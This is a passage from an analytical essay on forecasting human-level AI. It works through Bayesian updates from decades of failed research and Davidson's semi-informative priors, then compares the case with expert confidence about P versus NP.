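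The small models suggest that letting a network revise its answer many times can replace a lot of parameters. They are weak evidence about human-level AI, because a system built for one kind of puzzle needs no knowledge of chemistry, law or other people. Supporting Byrnes would require a similarly small model that, after training on a wide range of subjects, picks up new ones quickly. *I am worried about near term non LLM AI developments* takes this possibility seriously, and the discussion under it cites a prediction market that put the chance of an efficient model based on HRM reaching the level of GPT-4 at 12%, and later 9%. One commenter warned that such low prices are unreliable, because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for very little profit.

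## How much past failure should lower the estimate

Nobody looking for a new method has yet produced human-level AI. Many sceptics treat this record as a strong reason to doubt that an undiscovered simple method exists. The strength of that reason depends on how likely researchers were to find such a method if it existed.

Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either no simple method exists, or one exists and researchers have the same chance, h, of finding it each year. (This leaves out the view that they already have it.) Suppose also that someone in 1956 thought the two equally likely. If no method exists, seventy years of failure were certain. If one exists, the chance of seventy failures in a row is (1 − h)⁷⁰. Her probability that a method exists should now be:

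(1 − h)⁷⁰ / [1 + (1 − h)⁷⁰]

With h = 1%, the chance of seventy failures is about 0.49, and 0.49 divided by 1.49 is 33%. The table repeats this calculation for other values of h. Nobody has measured h, so these figures are only illustrative.

| Chance of finding it each year (h) | Chance of finding it within 70 years, if it exists | Probability that it exists after 70 failed years | Same, after 14 failed years |
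|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 48% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% | 33% | 46% |
| 5% | 97% | 3% | 33% |

If a simple method existed and researchers had a 5% chance of finding it each year, they would have only about a 3% chance of missing it for seventy years, so it makes more sense to conclude that there was nothing to find. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, they would most likely have failed whether or not the method existed.

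The last column assumes the search is only 14 years old. It took decades for computers to become powerful enough for neural networks, and the same could be true for a method nobody has recognized. If nobody could fairly test such a method before large networks became practical in 2012, the earlier failures are very weak evidence against it. At h = 5%, this change alone raises the probability from 3% to 33%.

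Seventy failures multiply the 1956 odds by (1 − h)⁷⁰, whatever those odds were. At h = 1% this roughly halves them, so someone who started at a probability of 90% should now be at about 82%.

Even if a simple method exists, researchers may not find it soon. Let h be the chance of finding it in a given year if it exists. After seventy years of failure, the chance of finding one in the next ten years is about 0.5% at h = 0.1%, 3% at h = 1% and 1% at h = 5%. It is low at h = 0.1% because the method would be so hard to find, and low at h = 5% because, after so many failures, the method probably doesn't exist. If only 14 of the seventy years count, the chance at h = 5% is 13%.

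People also don't know h, and failure should change their estimate of it. Suppose someone gives the three values equal weight, so that h averages 2%. After seventy failures, she should think it 33% likely that a method exists. If it does, she should give researchers only about a 0.5% chance of finding it each year, because the failures count most heavily against the high values of h.

### Laplace's rule

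In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. His example was estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing successes by attempts gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days.

Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 80% after three days. This formula, his rule of succession, gives the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

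The forecasting study that Davidson published in March 2021 begins by applying this rule to AI. It covers human-level AI reached by any route, including the known method, so its results are not estimates for an undiscovered simple method. By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years. With the two imaginary attempts, that makes one success in 66, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to the end of 2036 is:

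65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That is about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036.

Davidson doesn't believe this figure because the same rule gives implausible odds for 1956. With no failures on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Even the optimists at Dartmouth didn't promise that much, and people in 1956 already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Because the rule's forecast starts far too high, it is still too high after 64 failures.

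The early forecasts also depend on how one divides up time. If an attempt lasts two years, the chance of success in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%, although nothing about the research has changed. (The forecast for 2036 hardly moves, because by 2020 the real failures far outnumber the imaginary ones.)

The rule underlies the common reasoning that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. By this reasoning, it will probably stand for about another month, but the rule does not account for the fact that most buildings last much longer.

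### Four choices

Davidson's solution is to add a little general knowledge while still ignoring how AI works. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one report a year on how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether human-level AI exists yet. He calls her forecast a "semi-informative prior", a starting estimate that other evidence can then change.

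Her forecast depends on four choices. She chooses the probability that the first attempt, or trial, succeeds, written 1/N, and the number of "virtual successes", v, which determines how firmly she holds to that first guess. She also decides when the search began and what counts as one trial. The calculation above uses Laplace's rule, which sets N = 2 and v = 1, starts in 1956, and counts each calendar year as a trial.

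After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). With v = 1 this is 1/(N + n), and the chances of failure cancel in the same way as before. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then:

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With 64 failures and 16 years to go, Laplace's N = 2 gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 16/81, or 19.8%. Davidson's preferred N of 300 gives 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%.

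The same formula shows how much of this scepticism comes from the failures. In 1956, with no failures yet, N = 300 gave a 5.1% chance (16/315) of success within 16 years. The next 64 years of failure lowered the chance for a 16-year period by less than one percentage point. With N = 2, they lowered it from 94% to 19.8%. People who expected quick success have therefore learned a great deal from the failures, but those who expected the work to take centuries have learned very little, because 64 years without success is about what they expected.

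Davidson chose N = 300 by comparing AI with other ambitious technologies and with unsolved mathematical problems. This gives a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years and 50% within 299. He considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable for the first trial, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of success by 2036. The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other choice.

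To choose v, he considers how far a sensible person who started with a 1/100 chance a year would lower her estimate after fifty failures. With v = 0.1 she would drop to 1/600, which seems an overreaction, since fifty failures wouldn't be very surprising. With v = 10 she would only move to 1/105, which seems stubborn. He prefers values from 0.5 to 1, which give 1/200 and 1/150. At N = 300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

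The starting date also matters less than one might expect. At N = 300, Davidson's forecast is 4.8% if the count starts in 2000, when a very rich buyer could first afford a machine about as powerful as a brain, and 4.1% if it starts in 1945, when the first digital computer appeared. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Counting all those years equally would lower the forecast to 0.2%. Because hardly anyone was developing technology for most of that time, Davidson also weights each year by the technological progress made in it. Everything before 1956 then adds up to about 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%.

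The start date matters more when the assumed first-trial probability is higher. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%. In the table above, moving the start to 2012 makes a large difference at h = 5% and almost none at h = 0.1%.

### Counting research instead of years

Few people worked on AI in 1960, and tens of thousands did in 2020. Treating the two years as equal attempts is hard to defend, so Davidson also counts trials in two other ways.

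In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total research done on AI. He uses percentages because he doesn't know roughly how much research the task needs. A thousand researcher-years was a huge addition in 1960 but is a small one today. If he counted each researcher-year as one trial and the field kept growing steadily, his estimated chance of success in the coming year would be just as high after a thousand years of failure.

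He calculates the chance roughly as follows. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. The American research workforce as a whole grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which he takes as typical. A year of 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a typical year. The 64 failed years therefore count as 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With N = 300, the chance of success is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

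This estimate is twice the 4% from counting calendar years, even though it counts more failures. When N is large, extra failures do little to lower each trial's chance of success, and the extra trials still to come raise the total chance.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute anyone has used to train an AI system. The price of computing fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected it to fall another hundredfold by 2036. OpenAI spent roughly $4.6 million on training GPT-3. Davidson thought the most expensive training run by 2036 might cost anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion.

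The hard part is choosing the first-trial probability, and he averages the results of four methods:

- One compares how much research and compute each contribute to progress. It gives 11% by 2036.
- Another gives even odds of success by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, which he puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. It gives 12%.
- A much more demanding one gives even odds only by 10⁴¹ FLOP, a colleague's estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution. It starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's work, and gives about 18%.
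- The last spreads most of the probability evenly over the powers of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹. It gives 22%.

The forecast based on matching evolution is higher than the one based on matching one lifetime, even though matching evolution takes a hundred million billion times as much computation. It is higher because its count of failures starts at 10²¹ FLOP, a level that training runs had only recently passed by 2020, so almost all the failures happened before the count began.

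These are his results for human-level AI by 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

(For compute, the central and high figures already give half their weight to a late start.)

In the final mixture, Davidson gives each type of trial 30% of the starting weight and keeps 10% for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible. He then adjusts the weights according to how well each view predicted the past failures. His central forecast is an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With more cautious or more aggressive choices, the 2036 figure ranges from 1% to 18%.

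The adjustment for impossibility works like the two-hypothesis calculation. Suppose someone initially gives impossibility a weight of 20%. If her first-trial probability is 1/300, the failures through 2020 raise that weight only to 23%. At 1/100 it rises to 29%, and at 1/10 to 67%. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/50 to 1/10 therefore lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%, because repeated failure is stronger evidence of impossibility for someone who expected the task to be easy.

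Davidson concludes that past failure is weak evidence for a low probability. In his framework, anyone who gives human-level AI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before anyone had tried, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures mainly count against very high confidence that success is near.

This conclusion needs a correction before it applies to an undiscovered simple method. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, so 10% is a reasonable starting probability for impossibility in his question. But the brain doesn't show that a few pages of instructions would produce such intelligence. The probability that no simple method exists should therefore start much higher, which makes it a more plausible explanation for the past failures.

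### Objections to the method

Each trial in this framework is independent and has the same chance of success, like a roll of a die. Research doesn't work that way, because discoveries in one year make others possible later, and nobody could have built human-level AI in 1957. Davidson discusses this objection at length in his reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser.

He tested a more realistic version in which AI needs several independent parts and arrives only when the last one is finished. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25%, so that only the timing changed. This makes success much less likely in the early decades and somewhat more likely later. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring the steps to happen in order gives similar results. These versions assume nothing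 about how many parts were still missing in 2020, so they allow for the possibility that only one was.

That assumption strongly affects the estimate. Suppose we know that several parts are missing, that researchers have looked for each since 1956, and that each follows Laplace's rule. Each part then has a 20% chance of being finished by 2036. If three are missing, the chance that all three are finished by then is only 0.8%. Demis Hassabis named three missing abilities in April 2026, so this looks like a serious argument against his own forecast.

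But multiplying the chances is valid only if the parts are independent. If researchers had already solved 997 of a thousand problems, this calculation would still assume they had learned nothing that helps with the last three. In practice, one training method has improved many abilities together. Ho and colleagues fitted a single capability scale to 38 different tests, and that scale would work badly if each ability required a separate discovery.

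Davidson also considered other distributions and expects that reasonable ones would change his result by less than a factor of two. He admits his argument for this is inconclusive.

A more damaging criticism is that the first-trial probability is a guess. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a largely sympathetic guide to the study, says the framework depends very heavily on this number. (The guide gives the number as 4%, but that is the calendar-year forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant even odds of success by about 1980.) A commenter on the version of the guide posted on the forum LessWrong argues that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut first trial and that the estimate is useless.

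The reviewers suggested other comparisons for AI, including hard business problems and ancient dreams such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson agrees that his comparisons are weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Choosing N today also risks counting the failures twice, because anyone doing so knows that nobody succeeded in the first 64 years and may pick a higher N for that reason. Davidson has acknowledged that this could have made his own choice too cautious.

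It is fair to call the 8% a guess in mathematical form, but the claim about failure is stronger. For any N, the formula shows how much the failures should change a person's mind, and when N is in the hundreds, they should change it very little. To dispute this, the commenter would need to show that N should be small, and people who think AI is far away are unlikely to want a small N.

Another reviewer objected to using a single probability for this kind of uncertainty. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but people know much more about the first. After one head, Laplace's rule raises the unknown coin's chance of another head to two-thirds, while the fair coin stays at 50%. Davidson's framework captures part of this difference through the number of virtual successes, and the reviewer also granted that mixing several sets of choices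 helps somewhat. But a single figure of 8% doesn't show how easily the estimate could change.

Robin Hanson, who reviewed the study before publication, opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. This matters for the 8% because that estimate depends on many weights chosen by intuition. Readers can change these weights in Davidson's online tool.

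The method might also seem too optimistic about any long, unsuccessful search, such as the alchemists' search for the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that alchemy would need different inputs, with an earlier start, a lower first-trial probability and a much higher weight on impossibility. Few people work on alchemy now, so few new trials would occur. This is a good answer for alchemy, but it relies on the person using the formula, rather than the formula itself, to distinguish a promising project from a hopeless one.

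Finally, the method ignores visible progress. A programme that has solved nothing and one that is a month from success get the same forecast if they started on the same date. Davidson left progress out on purpose, because he wanted a starting estimate that people could adjust. He says the method isn't much use when better evidence is available, and gives the example of forecasting the next iPhone after Apple has announced the release date. He also thought the method overestimated the chance of human-level AI in the near future, because the AI systems of 2020 were still far from that level.

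### The forecast from 2026

Davidson calculated in advance that if human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from having five fewer years left, rather than from the five additional failures. With calendar years and N = 300, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and it would still round to 2.9% if the five failures themselves had no effect on the odds. By the end of 2026, with seventy failures and ten years left, that forecast is 10/379, or 2.6%.

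In Davidson's cautious scenario, the compute used for the largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold between GPT-3 and 2036. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates growth of 5× a year, which would produce the same increase in less than five years. Counting trials by compute instead of by years therefore gives many more failures since 2020, and many more trials to expect in the next decade.

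Both counts, however, leave out what AI systems can do. Counted by calendar year, 2026 is one more failure, just like 1957. Counted by compute, it is a long run of failures. That is hard to accept when, within about three years, AI systems have gone from doing tasks that take a person a few minutes to doing tasks that take many hours. With N = 300 and seventy failures, the chance of human-level AI in 2027 alone is 1 in 370. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. To move from 1 in 370 to even odds, a person needs evidence that is about 370 times as likely if human-level AI is about to arrive as if it isn't. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a start in 2000, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 126, and evidence about a third as strong is enough.

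The iPhone example shows that evidence can be that strong, but the recent trends are less conclusive than a release date. They make 2.6% by 2036 look much too low as an overall forecast. They don't by themselves justify even odds for 2027, though, because strong test results may not carry over to whole jobs.

An undiscovered simple method has no visible progress to measure. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look useless for most of its development, so even its developers might not know how close they were. Measured progress would be better evidence than the record of past failure, but with little of it available, a forecast has to rely more on that record.

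As another illustration, suppose someone starts with even odds that such a method exists and uses Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300. After seventy years of failure, she should put the chance that it exists at 45% and the chance that someone finds it in the next ten years at 1.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the figures are 37% and 2.1%. Counting AI papers is not a good way to improve these estimates, because most of them develop or apply the known method, for example by tuning language models, and are hardly attempts to find another.

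Automated researchers could change the forecast more than the past failures do. On Davidson's scale, where each 1% increase in research counts equally, multiplying all past research by ten equals about 55 years of typical growth. If automated researchers achieved that increase in the search for a new method within ten years, the 1.2% forecast would rise to about 6%. If none of the past seventy years counted as failures, it would be about 8%.

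## The comparison with P versus NP

Seventy years of failure is fairly weak evidence against an undiscovered simple method for human-level AI. Half a century of failure on P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, seems to have had a much stronger effect on expert opinion. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody has proved an answer, but most specialists are confident that it is no. People who argue about human-level AI sometimes cite this confidence, but much of it comes from something other than the failures.

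### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose an agency needs staff who between them speak French, German, Spanish, Polish, Czech and Russian. Ana speaks the first three, Ben speaks the last three, and Carla speaks French, German, Polish and Czech. The agency wants to know whether two people are enough. Ana and Ben together cover all six languages, which anyone can check by going through the list. Computer scientists call this kind of problem set cover.

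Three applicants can form only eight teams, counting the empty one. Each additional applicant doubles the number, so 100 applicants can form about 10³⁰ teams. Checking one proposed team takes only a moment, but a computer that checked a billion teams a second would need 40 trillion years to check them all.

An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for an input of size n, the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, the figure given above. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, since an algorithm that can solve a problem quickly can confirm a yes answer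 without being given a solution. The open question is whether NP contains anything else.

Set cover is one of the hardest problems in NP, meaning that a computer can translate any other NP problem into it in polynomial time. For example, a museum may want to know whether five guards standing at junctions can watch every corridor. The translation turns each corridor into a language, and each junction into an applicant who speaks the languages of the corridors that meet there. Five guards are enough exactly when five applicants can together speak every language. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every NP problem reduces to it.

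Stephen Cook found the first NP-complete problem in 1971. This was satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. A year later Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, including set cover. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all the others.

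### Two comparisons with opposite lessons

A simple method for AI might be like a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, which would be immensely useful but which nobody has found. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that designing AGI has a similar "flavor" to NP-complete problems. One of its arguments is that the gap between an easy class of problems and a harder one often depends on a single problem, whose solution would solve the whole harder class. The post calls this argument vague but compelling. It also predicts that building a superhuman intelligence will require reverse engineering the brain.

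The missing method might also be like a short proof that P differs from NP, which nobody has found. People often merge this comparison with the first, although the two lead to nearly opposite conclusions. Most experts think the fast algorithm doesn't exist, so the first comparison suggests that there is no simple method. Most also think that P differs from NP, so their failure to prove it mainly shows that a proof is difficult. The second comparison therefore leaves plenty of room for a simple method that exists but is hard to find.

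The second comparison appears in the discussion under Alexander Kruel's *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, a 2011 LessWrong post. Kruel had asked Goertzel where he would donate $100,000, and Goertzel chose OpenCog, the open-source AGI project he co-founded. In its roadmap, the project promised full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. One commenter, who said they knew software but little about AI, compared the project to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. Someone replied that people understand aeroplanes and Neolithic tools but don't understand AGI, so nobody can be sure which tools are inadequate.

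The commenter then offered a different analogy, a project to find an elementary proof that P ≠ NP. A few established results might be enough for such a proof if somebody saw how to combine them, just as present-day software tools might be enough for AGI. Nobody can rule out either possibility, but the commenter thought experience strongly suggests that neither is doable.

The commenter was right to doubt the roadmap, since OpenCog missed its date, but the reasoning has held up less well. The commenter thought an AGI program was unlikely to be small and tidy enough for existing programming methods. Programmers have since built language models with fairly ordinary tools, and the core of the training program fits into Karpathy's 200 lines. These models are not yet human-level, but program size doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

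### The argument from decades of failure

In 2006 Aaronson published ten arguments for P ≠ NP in *Reasons to believe*. The first, which he called the obvious one, is that after half a century nobody knows an algorithm for an NP-complete problem that avoids exponential time. He thinks it is usually a good strategy to conjecture that a mathematical object doesn't exist when decades of research have failed to find it and there had been no particular reason to expect it.

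His second argument is about industry. For some problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, people who needed fast methods had them long before theorists proved those problems were in P. Companies also badly want fast methods for NP-complete problems, but their programs work surprisingly well on some kinds of SAT problem and fail on others, such as those that come from factoring large numbers.

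Aaronson says that researchers' failure to prove P ≠ NP does not cancel out the evidence from their failure to prove P = NP, because P ≠ NP would be harder to prove. Someone could prove P = NP by finding a single algorithm, but proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every possible algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of.

Researchers also know in some detail why their usual techniques can't do this. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly. They showed that P equals NP with one such device but not with another. Many proof techniques work whichever device the computers have, so they can't settle the question. Researchers have since found two more such barriers.

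To see how much this asymmetry matters, suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that P = NP. These numbers are invented. She thinks researchers would have had a 50% chance of finding a fast algorithm by now if P = NP, but only a 5% chance of finding a proof if P ≠ NP. After both searches fail, her probability for P = NP is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. If she had given the search for an algorithm a 90% chance of success, it would be about 10%. To reach 1%, she would have to think researchers were about 99% certain to find the algorithm if it existed. So the failures are evidence for P ≠ NP, as Aaronson argues, but they don't easily explain near-certainty.

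Some of Aaronson's other arguments don't depend on how long anyone has searched. If P = NP, many other surprising things must also be true. For example, computers could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which much of modern cryptography assumes they can't. P = NP can't be more likely than any of these consequences. Aaronson also thinks the current situation fits P ≠ NP rather well, because people could recognize a solution to P versus NP but haven't been able to find one. If P equalled NP, we would expect such solutions to be easier to find.

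A reader named David objected in the comments that the obvious argument would have applied to many conjectures, some of which turned out true and some false. Aaronson answered that mathematicians often have little else to go on, and have learned from experience that they will be right more often than wrong. His answer defends the argument as a rule of thumb, which would apply to AI too, though it would be no stronger there than the calculations in the last section showed.

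### Near misses that never cross

Aaronson retired this list in 2014. He still thought it was mostly fine but believed he could now make the central point much better, and did so in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. The post puts the probability of P ≠ NP at more like 99% than 50%.

Aaronson was answering the physicist Luboš Motl, who held that partial evidence can't exist in discrete mathematics, which deals with separate objects such as graphs. Yet Motl was 99.9% sure of the Riemann hypothesis, which was also unproved and, as Aaronson pointed out, is about the prime numbers, which are discrete too. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, Motl's confidence was well placed, and it is an example of the justified belief he said was impossible for P ≠ NP.

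By 2014 researchers had proved that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, from airline scheduling to winning at *Super Mario Bros.* They had placed tens of thousands of others in P or in a similar class that allows algorithms to make random choices. Reductions link many of the problems within each group. A single polynomial-time reduction from any NP-complete problem to any problem in P would prove P = NP, but nobody has found one in half a century. A few problems, such as factoring, have not been shown to belong to either group.

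Aaronson gives the near misses even more weight than the missing link. Set cover provides one of them. An obvious fast strategy is the greedy one of always hiring the applicant who adds the most missing languages. In the example above, this means hiring Carla first, because she speaks four of the six. Covering the other two languages then takes both Ana, for Spanish, and Ben, for Russian, so the strategy results in three hires when two would be enough.

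How bad can this get? Suppose there are n languages and the best possible team has k people.

1. At any stage, those k people could cover all the languages still missing. At least one of them must therefore cover at least 1/k of the missing languages.
2. The greedy strategy picks somebody at least that good, so each hire reduces the number of missing languages to at most (1 − 1/k) of what it was.
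3. After t hires, at most n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ languages are missing, which is less than n/e^(t/k), where e is about 2.718.
4. When t reaches k × ln(n), this limit is n/n = 1. Fewer than one language is missing, so none is.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 languages, ln(n) is about 6.9, so if ten people could cover them all, the greedy strategy results in at most 70 hires. Vašek Chvátal published a guarantee of this kind in 1979.

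After a long series of partial results by others, Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that P would equal NP if a fast algorithm could always find a team at most, say, 0.9 × ln(n) times the size of the best one. Their method translates an NP-complete problem into a set cover puzzle in which a team of k people is enough if the answer to the original problem is yes, but every team needs almost k × ln(n) people if the answer is no. The fast algorithm could tell these two cases apart, and would therefore solve the original problem.

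If the gap in this translation had been slightly larger than ln(n), the greedy strategy would have distinguished the cases, and P would equal NP. The four-step calculation above is elementary, while the translation draws on some of the deepest work in the field. Neither depends on the other, yet both give exactly ln(n) as the boundary. Aaronson calls such a boundary an "invisible electric fence" and says he could give endless examples.

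He had just run into another one. With two colleagues, he found an algorithm for a family of games that takes about N^(log N) steps for a game of size N. They also found a way to translate a SAT problem with n variables into such a game of size about 2^√n. For a game of that size, log N is about √n, so combining the two results solves SAT in about 2^(√n × √n) = 2ⁿ steps, which is no better than trying every combination. A noticeably faster algorithm or a smaller game would have solved SAT in less than exponential time, which most researchers believe is impossible.

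P ≠ NP would explain why no fast algorithm ever crosses the border, whereas if P = NP, it is hard to see why unrelated results should keep stopping at the same place. Aaronson also says he can't think of any near misses in the other direction, where a slightly different number would have proved P ≠ NP.

The mathematician Gil Kalai also believes P ≠ NP, but he doubts that near misses deserve so much weight. He finds them weaker as evidence that P differs from PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Yet that claim follows from P ≠ NP, so it must be at least as probable. He finds them in some ways stronger as evidence for the conjecture that the Unique Games problem is hard, which far fewer people believe. So the strength of the near misses doesn't match experts' confidence very well.

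Timothy Gowers, another mathematician who firmly believes P ≠ NP, tried arguing the other side. He suggested that the fence might separate NP-complete problems only from the familiar kinds of fast algorithm, so an unfamiliar kind could solve them without contradicting any pattern so far. Aram Harrow, a physicist, observed that much of what researchers can do quickly relies on two kinds of structure: problems in which steady local improvement leads to the best answer, and problems that split into smaller ones. Either there are few good ideas to find, or researchers have found few because they all learned similar mathematics. The second possibility is just as relevant to AI, where nearly everyone now learns to train neural networks.

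### The dissenters

Richard Lipton, a complexity theorist who keeps an open mind about P versus NP, collected other people's reasons for ruling out P = NP in *Why Believe That P=NP Is Impossible?* (2009). He called the observation that nobody has found an algorithm "pretty weak", because scientific problems can stay open for a long time. Gowers commented that a class of problems often looks impossible until somebody invents the right tool.

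Lipton also objects to treating P as a synonym for "easy". An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but for an input of size 10 it needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. P could equal NP because of such an algorithm, with no practical benefit. Most people who looked for algorithms wanted practical ones, so they might have overlooked a hopelessly slow polynomial one. A reader of Aaronson's 2006 list remarked that its arguments also seemed to fit the view that P = NP with a large exponent, and Aaronson accepted this for four of the ten. P could also differ from NP while SAT takes only n^(log* n) steps, where log* n is at most 5 for any input that could fit into the observable universe.

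Lipton (2014), writing with Kenneth Regan, replied to Aaronson's 2014 post in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* with a historical case, linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of products given limited labour and steel. In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan gave the first algorithm proven to solve it in polynomial time. The *New York Times* announced on its front page that a Soviet discovery had rocked the world of mathematics.

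Lipton and Regan say that experts weren't surprised by this result, although it looks like a clear example of a fast algorithm arriving after a long wait. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in the 1940s, already solved the vast majority of cases quickly. They find it more interesting that Khachiyan's ideas also work, at least approximately, for semidefinite programs (SDPs), a much wider class of problems. They ask whether an argument like Aaronson's might have persuaded people before 1979 that SDPs were not in P.

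One of their examples is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm using SDPs can guarantee about 87.8% of the maximum number of links, while a fast algorithm that guaranteed more than about 94.1% would mean that P equals NP. Someone in the 1970s might have found such oddly specific numbers suspicious. Aaronson replied in the comments that the fence argument would instead have led to the conclusion that SDPs can't solve NP-complete problems, which is presumably true. His reply seems right, and Regan conceded that the facts might be on Aaronson's side.

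Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, goes further than Lipton and believes that P = NP. In a 2014 interview, he said that for some unimaginably large exponent M, there are so many algorithms taking n^M steps that he finds it hard to believe they all fail. He expects that any proof would show only that an algorithm exists, and he thinks people will never know what M is. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour gave a similar proof for a large family of problems about networks. It shows that these problems have polynomial-time algorithms, but for many of them it doesn't provide the algorithm.

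The sheer number of algorithms is a poor reason to expect a fast one, though, because theorists have proved that some problems require exponential time no matter which algorithm is used. Knuth's position is still useful for thinking about AI, because it resembles Nielsen's view that a simple algorithm for intelligence may exist although nobody will find a really short one. Even if a simple algorithm exists, one with Knuth's running time would be no more of a shortcut than searching through all possible programs.

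### What the experts think

William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled researchers on the question three times.

| Year | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 9% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% |

The rest said they didn't know or gave another answer, for example that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the question. In 2019, 99% of the respondents who had thought about the problem a great deal chose P ≠ NP. The respondents were volunteers who all knew the same evidence, so their agreement adds little to that evidence, but the polls show that Aaronson's 99% is an ordinary opinion among specialists.

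P versus NP was still open in late 2026. Gerhard Woeginger listed 116 claimed solutions from 1986 to 2016, 61 of them for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. Experts have accepted none of them. Progress towards a proof is slow. Theorists would like to show that some problem in NP needs a number of logic gates that grows faster than any power of the input length n. For a specific problem, the best they can prove is slightly more than 3n gates.

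Experts can also be surprised. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that a computer can carry out any calculation of t steps with memory of only about √(t × log t). The previous best result, from the 1970s, needed almost t, and hardly anyone had expected so large an improvement after fifty years. His theorem doesn't show that P equals NP, and it even brings theorists a little closer to separating P from PSPACE.

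### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is that human-level intelligence exists. One of Aaronson's 2006 arguments makes the contrast vivid. If P equalled NP in practice, he wrote, everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart, and evolution would presumably have taken advantage of that long ago. Evolution does not seem to have produced an animal that solves NP-complete problems quickly, but it did produce people. An argument that counts against the fast algorithm therefore counts in favour of AI. (It doesn't show that the method behind human intelligence is simple.)

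P ≠ NP wouldn't prevent human-level AI either. Gowers believes P ≠ NP but still expects computers to automate mathematical creativity one day. His reasons are that brains don't work by magic and that people solve special cases of hard problems rather than every case. Companies that sell software for planning delivery routes also stick to special cases.

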